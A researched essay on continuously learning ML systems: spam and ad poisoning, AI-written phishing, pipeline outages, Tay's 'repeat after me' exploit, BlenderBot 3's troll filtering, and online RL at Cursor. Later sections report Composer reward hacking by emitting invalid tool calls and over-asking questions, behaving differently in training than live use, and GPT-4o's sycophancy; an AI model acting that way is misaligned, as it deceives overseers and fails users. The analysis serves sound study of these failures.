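People make only a tiny share of the decisions. According to SBS, an Australian broadcaster, a team of 30 oversaw Facebook's system, which could act without their approval. Bursztein recommends giving staff a way to delay or stop processing while they investigate a faulty classifier, and having them practice using it. This matters more when models update automatically, because a poisoned model could otherwise keep making decisions and attracting more bad data while staff look for the cause.

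### Generative AI on both sides

Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) summarizes a study by the email-security company with Columbia University and the University of Chicago. AI-written messages were more formal and had fewer grammatical errors, and attackers seemed to be testing different wordings to see which got past filters. Columbia Engineering quotes the lead researcher as saying that attackers mainly used AI to write better emails, not to change their strategies. The study examined only malicious mail that Barracuda had caught, so the AI-written share of the mail it missed could be higher or lower.

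Attackers have since automated more of the work. *New AI phishing engine plugs into six chatbots to rewrite blocked scams* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a kit that tests scam emails against spam filters and rewrites the blocked ones until they get through. This shortens what Facebook calls the Mutate phase, which once required a person to work out what had gone wrong. Hiding a filter's response also becomes harder, because the kit checks whether its messages arrive.

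Varied wording makes it harder to recognize a scam by its text. In *Read This Paper to Get $50 Million* (2026), a study of mobile messaging scams, more than 95% of the messages resembled others in meaning but not in sentence structure. The researchers could not tell how many were AI-written. Defenders can rely on evidence that is harder to fake, as Facebook did in 2011. Google's advertising filters use signals that include account age, behavior and campaign patterns, according to its *Gemini is stopping harmful ads before people ever see them* (2026).

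Generative AI also makes attacks more profitable. In a 7,700-person experiment reported in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (2026), automatically personalized emails got nearly three times as many clicks as generic ones, at very little extra cost. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (2026) estimates that automation can make large phishing campaigns up to 50 times more profitable. The same study found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older language model, classified 97.25% of 381 emails correctly with no false positives. But a filter that wrongly blocked one legitimate email in 1,000 could easily show no false positives in a test that small, and that error rate would be far too high for a service the size of Gmail.

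One of the main benefits for defenders is faster handling of user reports, which shortens the delay before a report can be used. Wen (2024), in *Email scams surge over the holiday*, says a new language model at Gmail reviews 1,000 times more user-reported spam each day than before. Google also says its AI tools helped it act on more than four times as many reports about ads in 2025 as in 2024. A model that assesses each report could also catch false ones.

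However, a language model that reads reported emails is reading text written by attackers. Touil (*Microsoft*, 2026) reports that Microsoft's email security product caught almost 10,000 prompt injection attempts in four weeks. Prompt injection means placing instructions in a text so that an AI system reading it will follow them. These emails targeted AI assistants that read people's mail, but a similar message might cause an AI reviewer to label spam as legitimate. A filter trained on that label would learn the mistake.

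### Whether defenders are gaining ground

Google's 2024 post says Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware, and its earlier post *Understanding Gmail's spam filters* gives the same figure. This is the best-known figure, but it is almost useless for judging whether the amount of spam reaching users has changed. If the true rate rose from 99.90% to 99.95%, half as much spam would get through, but "more than 99.9%" would still be accurate. If the rate stayed the same and spammers sent twice as much, users would receive twice as much. Google also can't count spam that the filter misses and nobody reports.

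Google blocked or removed 8.3 billion ads in 2025, up from 5.1 billion the year before, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Ads Removed 8.3 Billion Ads* (2026). The increase could mean better detection, more attacks or stricter policies. Google says it caught over 99% of the bad ads before anyone saw them, but it can calculate that share only from the ads it eventually identified.

It is more useful to know how much harm reaches users and how many honest people the filter blocks. According to Wen, Gmail users reported 35% fewer scams in the first month of the 2024 holiday season than a year earlier. Google also says it cut wrongful suspensions of advertisers by 80% in 2025, so its ad filters probably didn't improve just by becoming stricter. These figures suggest progress, but they come from the company and cover about a year each. Users may also report fewer scams because the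 scams have become more convincing.

The gains may not last without continued work. Wen expected a second wave of attacks later in the same holiday season as scammers adjusted. Microsoft's *Email threat landscape* (2026) reports a sharp rise in phishing at the end of the third quarter of 2026. Phishing with QR codes declined, while phishing pages hidden behind CAPTCHAs (tests meant to block bots) became more common again. Attackers seem to switch methods as defenses change, like the spammer in Dalvi and colleagues' simulation.

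On this evidence, large companies are keeping up with attackers and sometimes gaining ground, but only by constantly updating their defenses. To judge the trend properly, outsiders would need to know how long attacks typically run before companies detect them, how long each defense works, and how much attackers spend to get around it. Companies rarely publish these figures, partly because attackers could use them too.

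## Outage records and engineer interviews on what breaks

Continuously updated systems also break without any attacker. The longest published record comes from Google. In *How ML Breaks*, Papasian and Underwood (2020) examined outages from almost 15 years of operation of one of the company's largest and oldest machine-learning pipelines. They sorted the outages by whether machine learning was at fault and by whether the fault came from coordinating one job across many machines. Most of the outages had little to do with machine learning and more to do with coordination.

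Huyen's lecture note *Data Distribution Shifts and Monitoring* (2022) reports that 60 of the 96 failures in the review had causes not directly related to machine learning. Many of these came from errors in the program that schedules the pipeline's steps or in how the pipeline joined data from several sources. *Demystifying ML in Production* (2021), by Google engineer McGlohon, cites the same review but describes 30% of failures as "inherent to ML" and 40% as inherent to distributed systems. Huyen's counts would put the machine-learning share at 37.5%, so the two summaries probably classify some failures differently.

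The review probably undercounts failures of learning, because it can include only failures that somebody noticed. A crashed program usually triggers an alarm, but a model that has learned something false keeps producing plausible numbers. In a talk about one such outage, Underwood (2021) warned that model quality is hard to monitor, so many incidents are first detected in public.

The two kinds of failure also overlap. In a second talk, *SRE for ML*, Underwood (2021) noted that once a model is stable, a drop in its quality often comes from a systems problem such as a stalled pipeline. If the model keeps training during the stall, an ordinary software fault can change its weights.

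### A stalled click stream

"Practical Lessons from Predicting Clicks on Ads at Facebook" (2014) describes how a data fault could mislead a model that keeps learning. The joiner, the program that matches ad impressions with clicks, labels an impression 0 if no click arrives in time. If a fault blocks the clicks while impressions keep arriving, the joiner labels every impression 0, and the model learns to predict that almost no one will click.

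This can happen quickly. Suppose a click model has a single weight, a step size of 0.01 and a predicted click rate of 3%. Its prediction falls to 1.5% after about 3,400 impressions labeled 0. If each of Facebook's 750 million daily users saw just one ad a day, that many impressions would take less than half a second. A real model has many weights and usually smaller steps, so it would take longer to go wrong.

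The auction relies on these predictions, so it would value almost every ad at close to zero and show fewer ads. The model would then get less data for correcting its predictions, even after the clicks returned.

The engineers suggest automatically disconnecting training from the joiner when the training data change abruptly, so that the model keeps its last weights until someone finds the fault. A complete stall is easy to detect. If users normally click 3% of ads, the chance of seeing no clicks in 1,000 impressions is less than one in ten trillion. A partial stall is harder to detect, because losing a tenth of the clicks would lower the rate only to 2.7%, and click rates also vary with the time of day.

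An ad company can make this cut-off sensitive because a false alarm does little harm compared with training on hours of false zeros. Meta's large ads model had only about 0.6% more error after seven hours without updates. The paper describes the stall as a hazard but does not report how often it happened or how well the cut-off worked.

### Cloudflare's outage of November 18, 2025

Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, has more reason to keep its updates running. Its bot-detection model scores each request on how likely it is to have come from a person rather than a program. The traits the model uses are listed in a feature file. A database query rebuilt this file every five minutes, and Cloudflare sent it to every machine in its network to respond quickly to new kinds of bots.

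Cloudflare (2025) published a detailed account of what went wrong. At 11:05 UTC, its engineers changed the permissions on the database. The query looked up a table's columns without specifying which database it wanted, and it could now see a second set of the same columns. The new feature file therefore contained many duplicates. The software that handled web traffic had room for 200 features, far more than the 60 or so it normally used, but the new file exceeded this limit. (Cloudflare describes the file as having doubled, which would make only about 120 features, and does not explain the difference.)

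On machines with the newer version of the traffic software, the bad file crashed the program and visitors got error pages. The same file caused a less obvious failure in the older version, which kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero. Customers who had set rules to block bots would therefore have blocked many real people.

An automated test detected the problem at 11:31, three minutes after the first errors reached customers, but most traffic did not recover until 14:30. Engineers spent most of that time finding the cause. The permission change was spreading gradually through the database, so every five minutes the query could produce either a good file or a bad one. The network kept recovering and failing again, which made engineers suspect an attack. By coincidence, Cloudflare's status page, which runs on other companies' machines, also went down. The team turned to restoring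 an old file at 13:37 and stopped the automatic updates at 14:24.

Cloudflare mentions no retraining in its account, so the failure came from frequent automatic publishing, not from the model learning something false. The engineers introduced the database change in stages, but the resulting file went to the whole network at once. Counting the features before publishing the file would have prevented the outage. Trying each file on a few machines first would probably have worked too, but would have slowed the response to new bots. Cloudflare has since promised to check its own files as strictly as it checks users' input and to add more switches to turn features off across the network.

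### Dependencies that nobody recorded

The query worked only while an unenforced assumption about permissions held. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015) describes how Google's machine-learning systems accumulate such weaknesses. Technical debt is the future cost of shortcuts engineers take to build something quickly.

One source of this debt is an undeclared consumer, a system that uses a model's output without the knowledge of the team that runs the model. Suppose an ads team saves its predicted click rates in a shared log, and another team uses them to block any ad with a prediction below 1%. The ads team then fixes a fault that made every prediction 20% too high. An ad with a prediction of 1.1% drops to about 0.92%, and the other team's system starts blocking it. The fix made the click model more accurate but disrupted a system the ads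 team didn't know existed. If the click model updates continuously, its predictions can also cross the threshold without anyone deciding to change the model.

A team can protect itself from changes in another system's output by using a frozen copy and replacing it only after testing a new one. But the copy goes stale, and somebody has to maintain several versions.

Two systems can also form a hidden feedback loop by influencing each other through their users. In an example from Sculley and colleagues, one system chooses the products on a web page and another chooses the reviews beside them. If the first improves, people click differently on the reviews, and the second learns from those clicks. Its new choices then affect which products people click. The two systems can also belong to different companies. For example, a bug in one investment firm's trading model can change prices, which changes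 what a rival's model does.

Random exploration can help with an ordinary feedback loop because engineers know which model to randomize, but with a hidden loop they may not know that another system is involved. Sculley and colleagues add that loops are harder to detect if they develop gradually, as they may when models update infrequently. They write from experience and give no counts, so their paper explains these failures well but can't show how common they are.

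### What engineers do to catch bad models

Interviews give a better idea of everyday practice. For *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022), Shankar, Garcia and colleagues interviewed 18 engineers who ran live models for uses including advertising, banking, chatbots and self-driving cars. They retrained their models anywhere from hourly to every few months, and none described a scientific method for choosing the interval. One engineer retrained daily so that nobody had to think about schedules or stale models. Another's model took three to four hours to retrain, so the team started each run when the last one finished.

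Seven of the engineers said frequent retraining handled ordinary drift. They had more trouble with missing or corrupted data, and with labels that arrived late. One engineer in finance waited at least two weeks to learn whether predictions were right and complained that "nobody is solving the label lag problem".

Ten of the engineers kept adding failures from the live system to the data they used to test new models. At one company, three people met weekly to review the failed predictions, and analysts then collected more examples like them. At another company, engineers working on the same model each tested it with a slightly different copy of the main test program, which made later faults harder to trace.

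Ten engineers also described releasing new models or major changes in stages. A model might first run in shadow mode, making predictions on live traffic without showing them to users, and then serve perhaps 1% of users before everyone gets it. Shankar and colleagues point out that shadow mode can't fully test a recommender, because users can't click on recommendations they don't see. Engineers therefore can't test how a model affects its own future data until they release it to some users.

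Staged release can be very slow. An engineering manager in advertising said it took more than three months to try out a new feature. A model that retrains every hour can't go through that process each time, so a company can test the design thoroughly but has to rely on quick automatic checks for most later versions.

When a bad version gets through, engineers usually restore an old model or switch to a simpler one, and look for the cause later. Some also put fixed rules around the model. One customer-service chatbot sometimes invented opening hours, so its engineers blocked any suggested reply that contained a time. They found this more effective than retraining the model to answer correctly.

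Engineers can't respond to a problem until they notice it. Companies often set alerts on every input and output, so many that some go off even when the model is fine. One engineer said about 90% of alerts needed no immediate action. Meanwhile, serious faults can go unnoticed. Another engineer recalled a code change that reversed some of the training labels. It would have lowered accuracy only slightly, and a colleague found it by chance while reading the code.

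A later version of the study, *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (2024), reports that deployment took as much manual work and teamwork as the earlier stages of building a model. The researchers had expected it to be easier to automate.

Interview studies like this are small, and the 18 engineers came from professional networks and online groups, so they may be more skilled than most. *It Comes in Notebooks* (2026), a newer study of how prototypes become products, covers only 13 people. A larger survey, *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Grundy and colleagues, 2025), found that 70% of 91 practitioners had run into problems with live models, most often with accuracy. Two-thirds of the respondents worked in teams of ten or fewer, so the results may not apply to the largest platforms. The paper also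 cites an earlier survey of 188 practitioners, in which most live models had no monitoring.

Better tools have not yet solved the problem. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 papers, articles and other sources. It found that software now does much of the detecting of problems, while people still do much of the investigating and fixing. Of the 78 sources that proposed a method or tool, 45 included no formal evaluation, and only nine tested their proposal on a live system.

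### Training the same model twice

Even a careful test of one version may not apply to the next. Anil and colleagues found that when Google trained an ads model twice with the same design, settings and data, the two copies' predictions could differ by as much as 20% on average. For example, one copy might give an ad a 2.7% chance of a click and the other 3.3%. The differences come from random starting weights, rounding, and small variations in timing when many chips train a model together.

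The two copies can be equally accurate overall, so progressive validation doesn't reveal the problem. Once live, they may show different ads, collect different clicks and become more different. An experimental model may therefore look better than the existing one only because that copy was lucky, and lose the gain when engineers retrain and release it.

Engineers who compare a new version with the old one therefore need to know how much the predictions of two identical training runs differ. If they differ by 17%, a 15% change may mean nothing, and engineers could easily dismiss a harmful change of that size. Averaging three copies of Google's model reduced the difference from 17% to 12%. Replacing a function inside the network with a smoother one reduced it to below 10% without running several copies, and made the model slightly more accurate.

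A system that continues training from yesterday's weights should vary less from day to day than one retrained from scratch. But Anil and colleagues warn that starting from old weights can keep a model stuck at a poor solution.

Two models can make the same predictions for different reasons. Suppose ads near the top of the page get more clicks, partly because they are more relevant. One model might attribute the clicks mostly to position and another mostly to relevance. Their predictions will match for the ads that Google usually shows, but the first model will predict too few clicks for a relevant ad in a low position and will probably show fewer ads. To reduce this problem, Google added a penalty for errors on unusual placements, such as a popular ad at the bottom of the page. With the penalty, two retrained copies of the model differed 85% less in how many ads they showed above the search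 results. A test on typical past data would have missed the difference because such data contains few of the placements where the models' predictions differ.

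## Case reports of Tay and other chatbots exposed to hostile users

Microsoft's chatbot Tay is the most famous failure of a system meant to learn from the public. Users got Tay to publish abuse, but there is little surviving evidence that it learned the abuse from them. The usual account is still that Tay learned hatred from its users. Harvard's *TayTweets with Trolls*, for example, presents Tay as a bot that refined itself on whatever people said to it.

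### Tay's sixteen hours

Microsoft launched Tay on March 23, 2016, on Twitter and the messaging apps Kik and GroupMe. The bot imitated a 19-year-old American, and Microsoft aimed it at people aged 18 to 24. Fortune (2016) quotes the company's pitch, "The more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets."

The blog Exploring Possibility Space (2016) compiled an hour-by-hour account from tweets and 4chan posts. At 11:00, a thread about Tay opened on a 4chan board whose members enjoy provoking people. For almost six hours they sent Tay offensive messages more or less at random, which produced some replies they found funny but, according to the blog, didn't corrupt the bot. At about 16:50, a Twitter user discovered that Tay would tweet any text that followed the words "repeat after me". Five minutes later, someone posted instructions on 4chan with a working example.

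Tay sent about 96,000 tweets in 16 hours, according to New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm*. That averages 100 a minute, too many for staff to check before they appeared. Microsoft began deleting the worst tweets and then took the bot offline. Snopes' *The Saga of Twitter Bot Tay* (2016) quotes its sign-off, which began "c u soon humans need sleep now".

In a statement reproduced in Gadget Hacks' *It Only Took Twitter 16 Hours to Make This Chatbot Racist*, Microsoft first blamed a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's "commenting skills". Peter Lee, a corporate vice president, later apologized in Microsoft's *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016). He wrote that the company had built filters, run user studies and stress-tested the bot, but had made "a critical oversight for this specific attack".

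### Echoes, odd replies and claims of learning

An article from The Verge, archived in the AI Incident Database, reported that many of Tay's nastiest tweets came from users telling it what to repeat. People then shared screenshots, some of which didn't show the command. A program that can't learn could have produced all of these repeated tweets. The command may have predated Tay, since a blogger later found "repeat after me" rules written for ALICE, an earlier scripted chatbot.

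Tay also gave offensive replies without the command. When a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay answered that he "learned totalitarianism from Adolf Hitler, the inventor of atheism". Exploring Possibility Space treats this as an ordinary error of text generation, in which the program joined words that often occur together without understanding the sentence. Microsoft had built Tay from public data, which contains plenty about Hitler, before the launch, so the bot could have given this answer to its first user. A few replies on sensitive subjects were scripted, including those about Eric Garner, who died in 2014 after a police officer put him in a chokehold.

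The claim that Tay learned from the abuse is common but poorly supported. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Tay the Racist Chatbot* (2016), Tay at first only repeated what trolls said but soon learned to say such things without prompting. Oscar Schwartz made a similar claim in IEEE Spectrum, citing Tay's reply about Ricky Gervais as an example.

Establishing lasting learning would require a phrase that users taught Tay that day and that Tay later used with someone who hadn't mentioned it. The phrase would also have to be unusual enough that it probably didn't come from the original data. The Gervais reply doesn't meet this standard. Exploring Possibility Space initially said that the trolls' phrases had entered Tay's language system, where the bot could reuse and recombine them. Its author then looked for later uses of those phrases, found none, and added an update saying that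 the paragraph was wrong.

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, goes further and regards the story as largely a media invention. Most of the evidence supports him on the question of learning. But the abusive tweets were real, and journalists didn't invent the idea that Tay was learning. Microsoft had advertised it, and said in its first statement that some of Tay's responses were inappropriate "as it learns".

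The failure to find reused phrases is also weaker evidence because the record is incomplete. Microsoft deleted many tweets, and editors on Wikipedia's *Talk:Tay (chatbot)* thought a full transcript was unlikely to exist. Tay may have learned some abuse that day, but the known examples don't show it.

### What Microsoft never disclosed

Microsoft never explained what the oversight was. PCWorld's *Microsoft deeply sorry Tay chatbot will bring it back when vulnerability fixed* noted at the time that Lee hadn't said how the attack worked. It is unclear whether "repeat after me" was a deliberate feature, a testing tool that engineers forgot to remove (the blog's guess) or a response Tay had learned from data. Microsoft also didn't say whether anything users typed that day changed the model.

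Outsiders disagreed about what kind of program Tay was. Researchers consulted by WIRED thought it probably used neural networks. A commenter on the blog, whose identity nobody has verified, claimed to have worked on an early version and said it was a search engine that had nothing to do with AI.

The remedy depends on how Tay came to produce abusive messages. If they came only from a command that users triggered, Microsoft could have fixed the problem by deleting the command. If Tay selected replies from a store of past messages that included users' own, it could have repeated abuse to strangers within minutes without retraining, and Microsoft would have needed to screen messages before storing them. Tay would be a case of poisoning in the same sense as the attacks on SpamBayes only if Microsoft was retraining the model on live conversations.

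### XiaoIce

In his apology, Lee contrasted Tay with XiaoIce, a Microsoft chatbot that some 40 million people were using in China. Its success had led the company to wonder whether a similar bot would work in a very different culture. Motherboard reported that XiaoIce had never faced the kind of abuse that Tay did.

This describes the difference more than it explains it. Chinese users may have been less interested in provoking the bot, or less free to try, since Chinese platforms censor political speech. XiaoIce may also have had better filters, or no command that let users dictate its words. The two bots differed in language, audience, platform and possibly design, so comparing them can't show which difference mattered. XiaoIce does show that a chatbot can serve tens of millions of people without failing as Tay did. But it is evidence that learning from the public is safe only if XiaoIce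 was learning from the public, and Lee's comparison doesn't establish whether it was.

### Bots that did pick up abuse

Two much smaller projects provide better evidence that bots can learn abuse. In 2014, Anthony Garvan released Bot or Not, a game that paired each player with a stranger or a bot and asked them to guess which. According to NDTV's *Not Just Microsoft's Tay*, the bot learned from earlier conversations and picked up racist language after the game went viral on Reddit. Imitating players was a sensible way to make the bot seem human, but it let hostile players directly influence what the next player read.

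Exploring Possibility Space quotes another developer, whose chatbot became "casually racist" within a day or two of starting. The developer traced the problem in the logs to one especially vitriolic user, then left the bot running instead of resetting it, to see whether it would recover. After a few months of other conversations, it made far fewer racist remarks but hadn't stopped entirely. Souly and colleagues later saw backdoors in language models fade in a similar way.

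Both accounts are anecdotes about hobby projects. But the developers knew how their bots learned, and one could trace the abuse to its source, which nobody outside Microsoft could do for Tay.

### BlenderBot 3 and its safeguards

In August 2022, Meta put a chatbot called BlenderBot 3 on a public website to study how a model could improve from talking to people. *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu et al., 2022) cites Tay as an example of the danger of doing this. Its subtitle says that the bot "continually" learns, but a footnote explains that the model is trained in large successive batches and not updated online. No user could therefore change what the bot said to the next user, and Meta had time to inspect the data before training on it.

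The site was open to adults in the United States, who could choose not to share their conversations. A separate model and a list of keywords checked each reply before the user saw it. If either flagged the reply, the bot changed the subject. It did the same if a user's message looked unsafe, to avoid getting drawn into a hostile exchange. Users could give any reply a thumbs up or down and choose a reason for a thumbs down.

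In early results, users flagged about 15 of the largest model's 9,197 messages (0.16%) as rude or inappropriate, and about 6 of a smaller version's 15,088 (0.04%). The counts are small and Meta collected them at different times, so they are weak evidence of which model was safer. The users behaved much worse than the models. Paid reviewers judged 31% of a sample of user messages to be bad, and 42% of the bad ones to be rude or inappropriate.

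### Telling helpful users from trolls

Before training on such data, Meta needed a way to recognize people who were trying to mislead the model. In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) built a test in which a model learns to classify messages as safe or unsafe using labels from simulated users. Each user labels about ten messages. "Helpers" label them all correctly, while ordinary "trolls" give the wrong label 80% of the time. The training set has only 200 messages, which makes the task hard enough to reveal differences between methods.

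The filters use cross-validation. The system trains a model on part of the data, has it predict the labels of the rest, and compares its predictions with the labels users gave. One filter removes each example where the two disagree. Another removes all examples from any user who disagrees with the model too often. A third removes the worst users first, then the suspicious examples from everyone else.

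The table shows the final model's error rate (%), where random guessing would give 50%. The trolls in the last column are "gaslighters". They submit only unsafe messages, worded to be hard to recognize as unsafe, and label them all safe.

| Training method | Helpers only | Half ordinary trolls | Half gaslighters |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 4 | 31 | 21 |
| Remove suspicious examples | 5 | 19 | 31 |
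| Remove suspicious users | 6 | 23 | 38 |
| Remove both | 5 | 12 | 28 |
| Perfect removal of troll data | 4 | 8 | 5 |

Against ordinary trolls, the combined filter came fairly close to perfect removal. One wrong label from a user could be an honest mistake, but eight out of ten probably aren't. Removing whole users did worse on its own because it also discarded trolls' correct labels. The combined filter caught 83% of the troll examples, but only 54% of what it removed was troll data.

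Against gaslighters, all three filters made the model worse than no filter. Ju and colleagues suggest this is partly because the model that judged users was trained on data with no correctly labeled examples of disguised unsafe messages. None of their methods beat ordinary training against this kind of troll, which they consider realistic.

The study also tested 527 real messages from 81 BlenderBot 3 conversations, and a method that considered a user's other messages identified bad ones better than a method that judged each message separately. But a troll could leave little history to judge by opening a new account for every few messages, much as spammers buy accounts to get around Gmail's limits. The study also covers only one round of learning, so it doesn't show whether errors would grow if each model helped filter the next one's data.

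### What Meta gained from the conversations

The main result of the program was a retrained model, BlenderBot 3x, published in June 2023, ten months after the launch. In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) also released more than 353,000 conversations with identifying details removed. They classed a conversation as adversarial if a safety filter flagged more than 5% of its messages, and about 30% of participants had such conversations. The bot's replies were inappropriate 2.4% of the time in adversarial conversations and 0.6% in the others.

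Hostile users mostly used the feedback buttons honestly. Even in adversarial conversations, paid reviewers approved of 81% of the replies that users had liked, compared with 77% of those that got no feedback. Noise in the feedback was a larger problem. Across all conversations, reviewers approved of 90% of liked replies and 82.5% of replies without feedback, so a like added only modest information. They also approved of 46% of the replies that users had flagged as inappropriate.

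This may be why filtering out unreliable users helped less than it had in the simulation. Xu and colleagues trained a reward model, which scores replies as good or bad, on 94,428 thumbs up and down from users. It agreed with paid reviewers 80.7% of the time, and filtering raised that only to 82.0%. A reward model trained on 22,928 judgments from paid reviewers reached 88.8%. The test favored this second model because paid reviewers also supplied the test judgments, but the gap is large given that the model had about a quarter as much data.

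One of the experiments comes close to testing the popular account of Tay. The researchers trained a smaller version of BlenderBot 3 to imitate what its users had written, including the abuse. The share of its replies that the reward model rated as good fell from 83.3% to 79.0%. This made the bot worse but didn't ruin it, perhaps because it was still training on its original data too. Training directly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings raised the share to 85.1%, but the replies became less similar to ones written by experts. Using the best reward model to label the bot's past replies raised the share to 90.4%, and a second round raised it to 94.5%. These scores are somewhat inflated because the same reward model labeled the training data and graded the results.

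The first round of this training improved the model's replies but lowered the share of safe ones in the most hostile conversations from 64.2% to 59.8%. The researchers then taught the model to answer unsafe messages with a stock line about changing the subject. This made more than 99% of its replies safe, but the model began using the line in harmless conversations too, and its quality score fell to 39.7%. The researchers fixed this by varying the line, having it mention the topic at hand, and training the model not to use it in harmless conversations. With those changes, 99.6% of replies to the most hostile users were safe and the quality score returned to 90.4%.

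In the final comparison, human evaluators rated 94.4% of BlenderBot 3x's responses as good, compared with 85.3% for the original. This showed that a chatbot could improve from conversations with a public that included many trolls. But Meta relied on paid reviewers, existing safety data and months of work between versions, most of which an automatic system that updated every day would not have.

### What a few famous cases can establish

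The cases of Tay and Bot or Not can't show how often such systems go wrong, but Tay's case shows that hostile users can find a weakness within hours and share it within minutes. Microsoft had tested Tay but missed a weakness that anyone could exploit by typing three words.

Meta measured rates of hostile use for BlenderBot 3, but they may not apply to other products. Meta attracted its first users partly by advertising a free research demo, and people who try such a demo may enjoy testing its limits. A paid assistant for accountants would probably attract fewer trolls, though an attacker might have more to gain. These cases provide little evidence about the influence of users who mean no harm, which was the main concern when OpenAI's GPT-4o became sycophantic in 2025.

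## Reports from language models trained on live user feedback

Meta took ten months to train a better model on BlenderBot 3's conversations. The coding-tool company Cursor has shortened this process to a few hours for two of its own models. OpenAI and Meta have also trained chatbots on users' reactions, but in separate versions weeks or months apart. Nearly everything known about these systems comes from the companies that built them. Several of their reports do describe what went wrong, unlike most accounts of ad and recommendation models.

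### Cursor Tab

Cursor's Tab model predicts the next change a programmer will make. It may show a suggestion each time the programmer types a character or moves the cursor, and the programmer accepts it by pressing the Tab key. According to Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, so Cursor has plenty of data on which suggestions people accept.

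Wrong suggestions are distracting, and sometimes nobody could guess what the programmer will do next, so the model also has to learn when to show nothing. One solution is to train a second model to filter out weak suggestions, as GitHub did for Copilot in 2022. Cursor instead trained the Tab model itself with reinforcement learning. In a simplified version of its reward, an accepted suggestion scores 0.75, a rejected one scores −0.25, and showing nothing scores 0. If users accept a suggestion with probability p, its average reward is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), or p − 0.25, so showing it is better than showing nothing only when p is above 25%. The real reward also depends on the suggestion's size and on further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

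To raise the average reward, Cursor uses a policy gradient. The policy π(a|s) is the probability that the model takes action a in situation s, and R is the reward. The method rests on this equation:

gradient of average reward = average of R(s, a) × ∇ log π(a|s)

The term ∇ log π(a|s) is the direction in which to move the weights to make action a more likely. The system takes a sample of suggestions that users saw, multiplies the direction for each one by its reward, and averages the results. Accepted suggestions become more likely and rejected ones less likely. One acceptance counts as much as three rejections, so the rewards average to zero at the 25% acceptance threshold.

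The equation holds only if the actions come from the model being trained. Suppose Tab can complete a line in two ways, A and B. Users accept A 35% of the time and B 55%, so the average rewards are 0.10 and 0.30. If the current model shows each half the time, then in 100 displays A earns a total reward of 5 and B earns 15, and the update moves the model toward B. If an older version showed A 90% of the time, then in 100 displays from its log A earned 9 and B earned 3. The same calculation on that log would move the current model toward A, the worse suggestion.

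YouTube dealt with this problem by reweighting its old logs, which adds noise. Cursor gets on-policy data by releasing each new version to users and training the next one on their reactions. Each round of release and data collection takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. These figures imply that the number of accepted suggestions barely changed (0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01), so the main benefit was fewer unwanted interruptions. Jackson and colleagues don't give the original accept rate, and the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from updating every two hours and how much from the new reward. The training also creates a feedback loop, because once Tab learns to show nothing in some situation, it stops collecting reactions there, much as a recommender collects none for a video it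 has stopped showing.

### Composer's five-hour cycle

Composer takes on larger jobs that involve reading files, editing them and running commands. Cursor trains it mainly in simulated coding environments. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that a computer is easier to simulate than the person using it. Federico Cassano, who worked on the model, says in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that Composer can sometimes tell a simulated environment from a real one, and behaves differently in training than in live use. In March 2026, Cursor reported that it had also begun training Composer on real use.

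In each cycle, software on users' machines records how they respond to the current version of the model. Cursor converts billions of tokens from these interactions into reward signals, which it uses to update all of the model's weights. It then runs the new version through test suites, including its own coding benchmark, CursorBench, and releases it if it is not significantly worse than the current one. The cycle takes about five hours, so users may get several versions in a day.

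The short cycle keeps the data on-policy or nearly so. Jackson and colleagues say that the reward is still noisy and that the model improves only with large batches. Training on older data would also be more likely to push a behavior past the point where it helps.

In A/B tests on Composer 1.5, Cursor reported these changes:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Composer's edits stay in the code | +2.28% |
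| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Latency (time to respond) | −10.3% |

These gains are modest and believable, but Cursor doesn't report the margins of error, the number of users or the length of the test. Part of the reward depends on the model's edits, so the first measure may overlap with what the model was trained to increase. The fall in latency is ambiguous because a model can also respond faster by attempting less.

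### Broken tool calls and clarifying questions

Reward hacking means raising the score without doing what the score was meant to measure. Cursor describes two cases in which its Composer model avoided a bad score by not doing the work.

Composer has to write a tool call in a set format to read a file or run a command. Cursor's system originally discarded any example with an invalid call, probably because such examples looked like faulty data. Composer then learned to produce invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. This probably happened because each failed attempt received a negative reward, which made similar attempts less likely, while an invalid call received no reward and so became more likely by comparison. Cursor fixed the problem by keeping the invalid calls and counting them as negative examples. Cursor doesn't say how its engineers noticed the problem.

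The second case was subtler because a coding assistant is often right to ask a question, such as when a request is ambiguous. But Composer got no penalty for code it hadn't written, so asking was always safer than making a risky edit. Because of a quirk in the reward, this incentive never reversed, however rarely the model edited. Engineers monitoring the share of responses with edits saw it falling and changed the reward to stabilize it. Jackson and colleagues write that editing would have dropped sharply without that change.

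Tab's reward has a similar structure, since showing nothing earns 0 and a rejected suggestion loses points. This was intentional for Tab, because a programmer can keep typing without a suggestion. But if Composer doesn't attempt a bug fix, the user who asked for it still needs the bug fixed.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's best-known failure with user feedback involved batch retraining rather than live updating. The company improved GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, through what it calls mainline updates, and had released five major ones in about a year. For each, it trained the model on stored data, tested the result and then released it. A user's thumbs-up could affect a later version, but not the one they were talking to.

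OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the April update made ChatGPT more sycophantic, meaning more likely to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores each response with a weighted combination of reward signals. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, including fresher data and better use of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

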